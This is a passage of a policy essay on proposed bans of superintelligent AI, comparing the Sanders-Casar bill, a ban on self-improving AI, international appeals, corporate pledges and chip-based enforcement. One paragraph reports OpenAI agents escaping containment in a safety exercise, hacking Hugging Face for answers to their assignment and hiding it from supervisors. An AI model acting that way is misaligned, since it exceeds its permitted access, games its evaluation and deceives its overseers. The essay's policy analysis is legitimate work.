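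Enforcement also has to begin earlier for a capability ban than for a ban on a use. If police illegally use live identification in the street, stopping the search ends most of the harm. But a company would break a capability ban inside a data centre, perhaps months before it released a product. By the time outsiders noticed, the company might already be using the system internally, or somebody might have copied it.

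A ban on superintelligence must also bind the companies and governments that most want it. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war has no comparable substitute for it, whereas a police force that gives up live identification still has its detectives.

A ban on inputs avoids the need to define a dangerous capability. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. Construction is easy to see, but the bill could also stop centres unrelated to superintelligence, and developers could keep training models in existing centres.

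### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence directly, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill on 23 September 2026.

Sanders's superintelligence bill would ban any AI system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

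The first definition seems to have narrowed before the sponsors introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while press accounts of the bill mention only systems that exceed it. The bill might not cover a system that only matches human performance, which the earlier wording would have covered.

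Both definitions are hard to apply. Whether a system beats people in "most" domains depends on how an evaluator divides human thought into domains. A model could outdo every programmer and virologist and still do worse than people in half the categories on a long list. Nobody can safely test the second definition by letting a system try.

The bill therefore also bans systems with "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying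 the system's own functions. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, and using a system only inside the company counts as deploying it.

This part of the bill would have the greatest immediate effect. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. By their account, the bill would outlaw systems that people already use. Because the bill also bans possession, a university that had downloaded a model with one of the traits could commit an offence by keeping it.

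Supporters can fairly argue that the bill has to ban precursors to superintelligence, since a law that waits for superintelligence itself comes too late, but the precursor clause is very broad. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. A model that can design a new drug may also be able to help design a poison, and the reported wording does not distinguish between the two. San Francisco had to amend its face recognition ban within months because it covered employees' iPhones. The precursor clause would probably need exceptions just as quickly, or prosecutors would have to ignore most breaches.

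**Exempt bodies.** The ban applies to any "person". American courts presume that this word excludes the federal government unless a law indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Unless the bill's definitions expressly include federal agencies, the Pentagon might lawfully build systems that private laboratories are banned from building. The gap would be smaller in practice because the military buys its most advanced models from companies, which the ban covers.

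*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. *Reason* magazine objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so almost no one would be convicted if the law required intent. But punishing recklessness leaves researchers unsure when their work becomes a crime.

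The ban on superintelligence is permanent. A separate pause on advanced AI would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan says the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

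The pause continues if officials do nothing, just as live identification stays restricted in EU countries that have not authorised it. But a president who disliked the pause could end it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules.

The threshold would also become less effective over time. The AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, while a 2025 Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket set its threshold at 10^26. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and the pause might then not cover an equally capable model.

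Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It lapses in early January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. The 2025 bill was much more cautious. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the government would test advanced systems and propose options for oversight, up to nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely.

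### A narrower ban on AI that builds AI

In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term only once, without defining it.

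A ban's effect depends heavily on how it defines the banned capability. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, distinguishes AI R&D automation, the growing delegation of research to AI, from recursive self-improvement, which often means the full automation of that research with no human intervention. AI companies are somewhere between the two. According to Anthropic figures reported in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

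A ban on full automation would leave all of this legal. Even 99% automation might be legal, because a company could keep one employee to approve every experiment, much as police can wait until a crowd has gone home before they search the recording. A ban on research that AI "greatly accelerates" would probably outlaw the leading companies' current work.

Legislators could instead base a ban on the measured speed of AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The company reaches it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

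Her judgement rests on a study by her employer, the nonprofit evaluator METR, though she did not work on it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. A company can act on such an estimate, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had passed a factor of two.

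### The international calls of 2025

Two public appeals preceded these bills. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include a use ban, on AI control of nuclear weapons, and something closer to a capability ban, on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The second contains an exception, and it restrains very little if a laboratory manager can give the authorisation.

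The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a shorter statement that October. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. A one-sentence statement can unite people with such different views because they don't yet have to agree on definitions, penalties or inspectors.

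The two documents also differ from the Sanders and Casar bill in how their bans would end. The institute's prohibition would last until its two conditions were met, though nobody is assigned to decide when they have been. The bill has no such conditions, so a future Congress convinced that superintelligence was safe would have to repeal it.

The end of 2026 is weeks away. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The red lines call depends on US agreement more than on almost any other country's.

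### Reasons for a capability ban and objections to it

Supporters mainly fear losing control of AI. Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let industry leaders make the systems more advanced if they acknowledge they are losing control. He compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. His announcement also cited an incident, described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and told one another that it went against their supervisors' instructions.

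The incident is good evidence that developers cannot yet contain their systems reliably, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because better containment might also have prevented it. Some people in the industry want the ban anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games.

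Other critics of the industry think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long wanted an AI agency and accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

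Reason objects to punishing people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Laws sometimes punish people for possessing something dangerous, such as nerve gas, usually when the danger is clear and it has few innocent uses. AI that speeds up research has many innocent uses, so the objection is stronger against the precursor clause than against a ban on systems that could destroy humanity.

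Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the assumptions behind such bans. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect rapid progress, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and consider society's resilience to AI risks the most neglected defence.

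If opponents of a broad ban are right, governments will have time to foresee particular harms and respond, and a broad ban would sacrifice benefits for little gain. Supporters of a ban think that one failure could leave nobody able to respond. Resilience would help in either case, but it offers little protection against a system that can defeat the institutions meant to resist it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast and how far a system could get before anyone stopped it, and it cannot be resolved by looking at past technologies.

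### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's pause

Companies have also set limits on themselves, but two of the best-known commitments have already ended. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles that ruled out certain applications, including weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. A targeting aid could also fall outside the "principal purpose" wording if the company described it as a general tool for analysing images.

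Google removed the list in February 2025. In its new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and says likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. Google replaced a categorical ban with a test it applies case by case. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership to explain the change. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

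That is a serious argument, since an army that defends a democracy may need good software. It justifies some military work, but it doesn't justify Google's decision to drop the limit on surveillance as well.

Anthropic's commitment came closer to a capability ban. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put matching safeguards in place. That version already allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. The October 2024 version added that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment to pause because of the same concern about rivals that had earlier justified an exception.

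Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on risk and to delay development under certain conditions, including that it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

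Critics can fairly reply that a promise to stop mattered only if it held when stopping would hurt the company, and that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. The company's argument is still hard to dismiss, because a pause by one developer does not stop the others. That is a reason to bind all developers at once by law, as the legislators propose. Some industry leaders say they would accept a joint slowdown. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries did too. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

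### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the American military on terms that set two other limits, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic kept both limits and faced consequences for doing so.

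Amodei refused publicly in February. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. On surveillance, he warned that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for illegal surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Elected governments normally make such decisions, but "every lawful purpose" gives little protection where the law does not yet address what the technology can do.

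The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military use of a company's products. Anthropic challenged two such designations, made under different laws, in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

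The appeals court's reasoning makes limits that depend on a supplier harder to keep. A developer can enforce a use limit by training a model to refuse, but the government can now describe that safeguard as a vulnerability. The dispute also shows that an executive branch may strongly resist even narrow limits on its own use of AI. Congress could still bind the Pentagon by statute, as it does when it attaches conditions to military budgets, whereas Anthropic had only a contract. The AI Act avoided such a fight by excluding national security entirely.

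### Six questions for each limit

The table compares the two proposed laws, the two public calls and the two withdrawn commitments. Entries for Casar's narrower ban are provisional because he has only outlined it.

| Limit | Who is exempt | What falls just outside | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs | What ends it | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | Possibly federal agencies | Strong systems with no listed trait | The new department, mainly from developers' plans | Up to 20 years in prison | Repeal; for the pause, new rules | Time to catch up, without a treaty |
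| Casar's ban on self-improvement | Undecided | Research with a token human in charge | Company staff and invited evaluators | Undecided | "Better control" of the situation | Faster research |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Nobody | Systems that only equal people | Undecided | Nothing yet | Scientific consensus and public support | Little, if everyone joins |
| Red lines call, 2025 | For a treaty to decide | Self-improvement that a human authorises | A future treaty body | For a treaty to decide | For a treaty to decide | The banned uses, if it stays out |
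| Google's pledge, 2018 | Nobody | Military tools that are not mainly weapons | Employees | Protests and lost staff | Google's decision, in 2025 | Military contracts |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | Nobody, but looser duties if rivals went ahead | Models just below a threshold | Anthropic's own testers | Lost trust | Anthropic's decision, in 2026 | The lead |

The bill has the strictest penalties of the six, but a long prison sentence deters little if nobody outside a company can tell what its model does. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but the company still redacted parts of the report before publication. A regulator would need the right to inspect without an invitation. The bill's approval procedure might provide that right for declared projects, but it would do less to help find undeclared ones.

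How much a rival gains from a pause depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, a short pause would help China less than his talk of a race implies, since a country with a one-year lead could stop for six months and still be ahead. But if AI has doubled the speed of research, the rival could make about a year of progress at the old rate in those six months, and the lead could disappear. Chinese researchers have published a five-stage roadmap to self-improving AI, though IBTimes UK's *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026) notes that they also describe a shortage of computing power and unsolved safety problems.

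An international agreement would remove much of this cost. The bill would direct the United States to seek one, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The think tank RAND wants to keep American options open and does not propose a ban, but it recommends building tools to monitor computing power and verify possible agreements, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*.

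### Chips make enforcement easier

A capability ban should be much easier to enforce than a ban on face recognition. Any police force can buy matching software and run it on ordinary computers, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. A handful of companies design these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the machines that print their finest features.

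An inspector who knows where the large clusters of AI chips are can ignore nearly every other computer in the country, because a training run of 10^25 operations would take too long on a few chips. In training, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would take about 290,000 chip-days. That is about a month with 10,000 chips, three days with 100,000, and more than 60 years with a dozen.

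Counting chips works best against the next big training run. It works less well against progress that needs little extra computing, such as a better training method or a tool that lets an existing model work longer without help. A laboratory might also split one project among several sites, and smugglers have already moved restricted chips across borders. A finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. Counting chips can't recover stolen files, though the scarcity of chips limits who can run many copies of the model.

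### Where the comparison with face recognition breaks down

A local ban on police face recognition gives residents some protection even if other cities have no ban, so American cities such as San Francisco could experiment one at a time. A national ban on superintelligence would not protect people if another country built a system that escaped control. A capability ban therefore depends far more on agreement among the countries able to build the system.

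Exceptions to these bans are also more dangerous. If a face recognition law allows one search in a hundred, the harm is limited to the people scanned in that search, and a judge can refuse the next request. This is why the Act's exception for abducted children is tolerable. But a single exempt project to build superintelligence could cause all the harm the ban was meant to prevent, and that harm might be irreversible.

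If each exempt project independently has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible disaster in any year, the chance of at least one disaster from *n* projects over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). If *p* is 1%, one military project running for ten years carries a risk of about 10%, and five carry a risk of about 40%. Nobody knows the real value of *p*. If it is close to zero, as some critics of the ban believe, the exceptions add little risk, but there would also be little risk without any ban.

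An exemption for armed forces would be especially dangerous because they have the strongest reasons to want one and they work in secret. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining it. The chips and power stations used for AI are easier to see than germs in a laboratory, but a government that controls the site can still keep outsiders from learning what the chips are doing.

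An early ban may still help, as it probably did with blinding lasers. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, but AI companies already rely on a precursor to it, AI that does much of their research, so banning that precursor would take away a tool they use every day.
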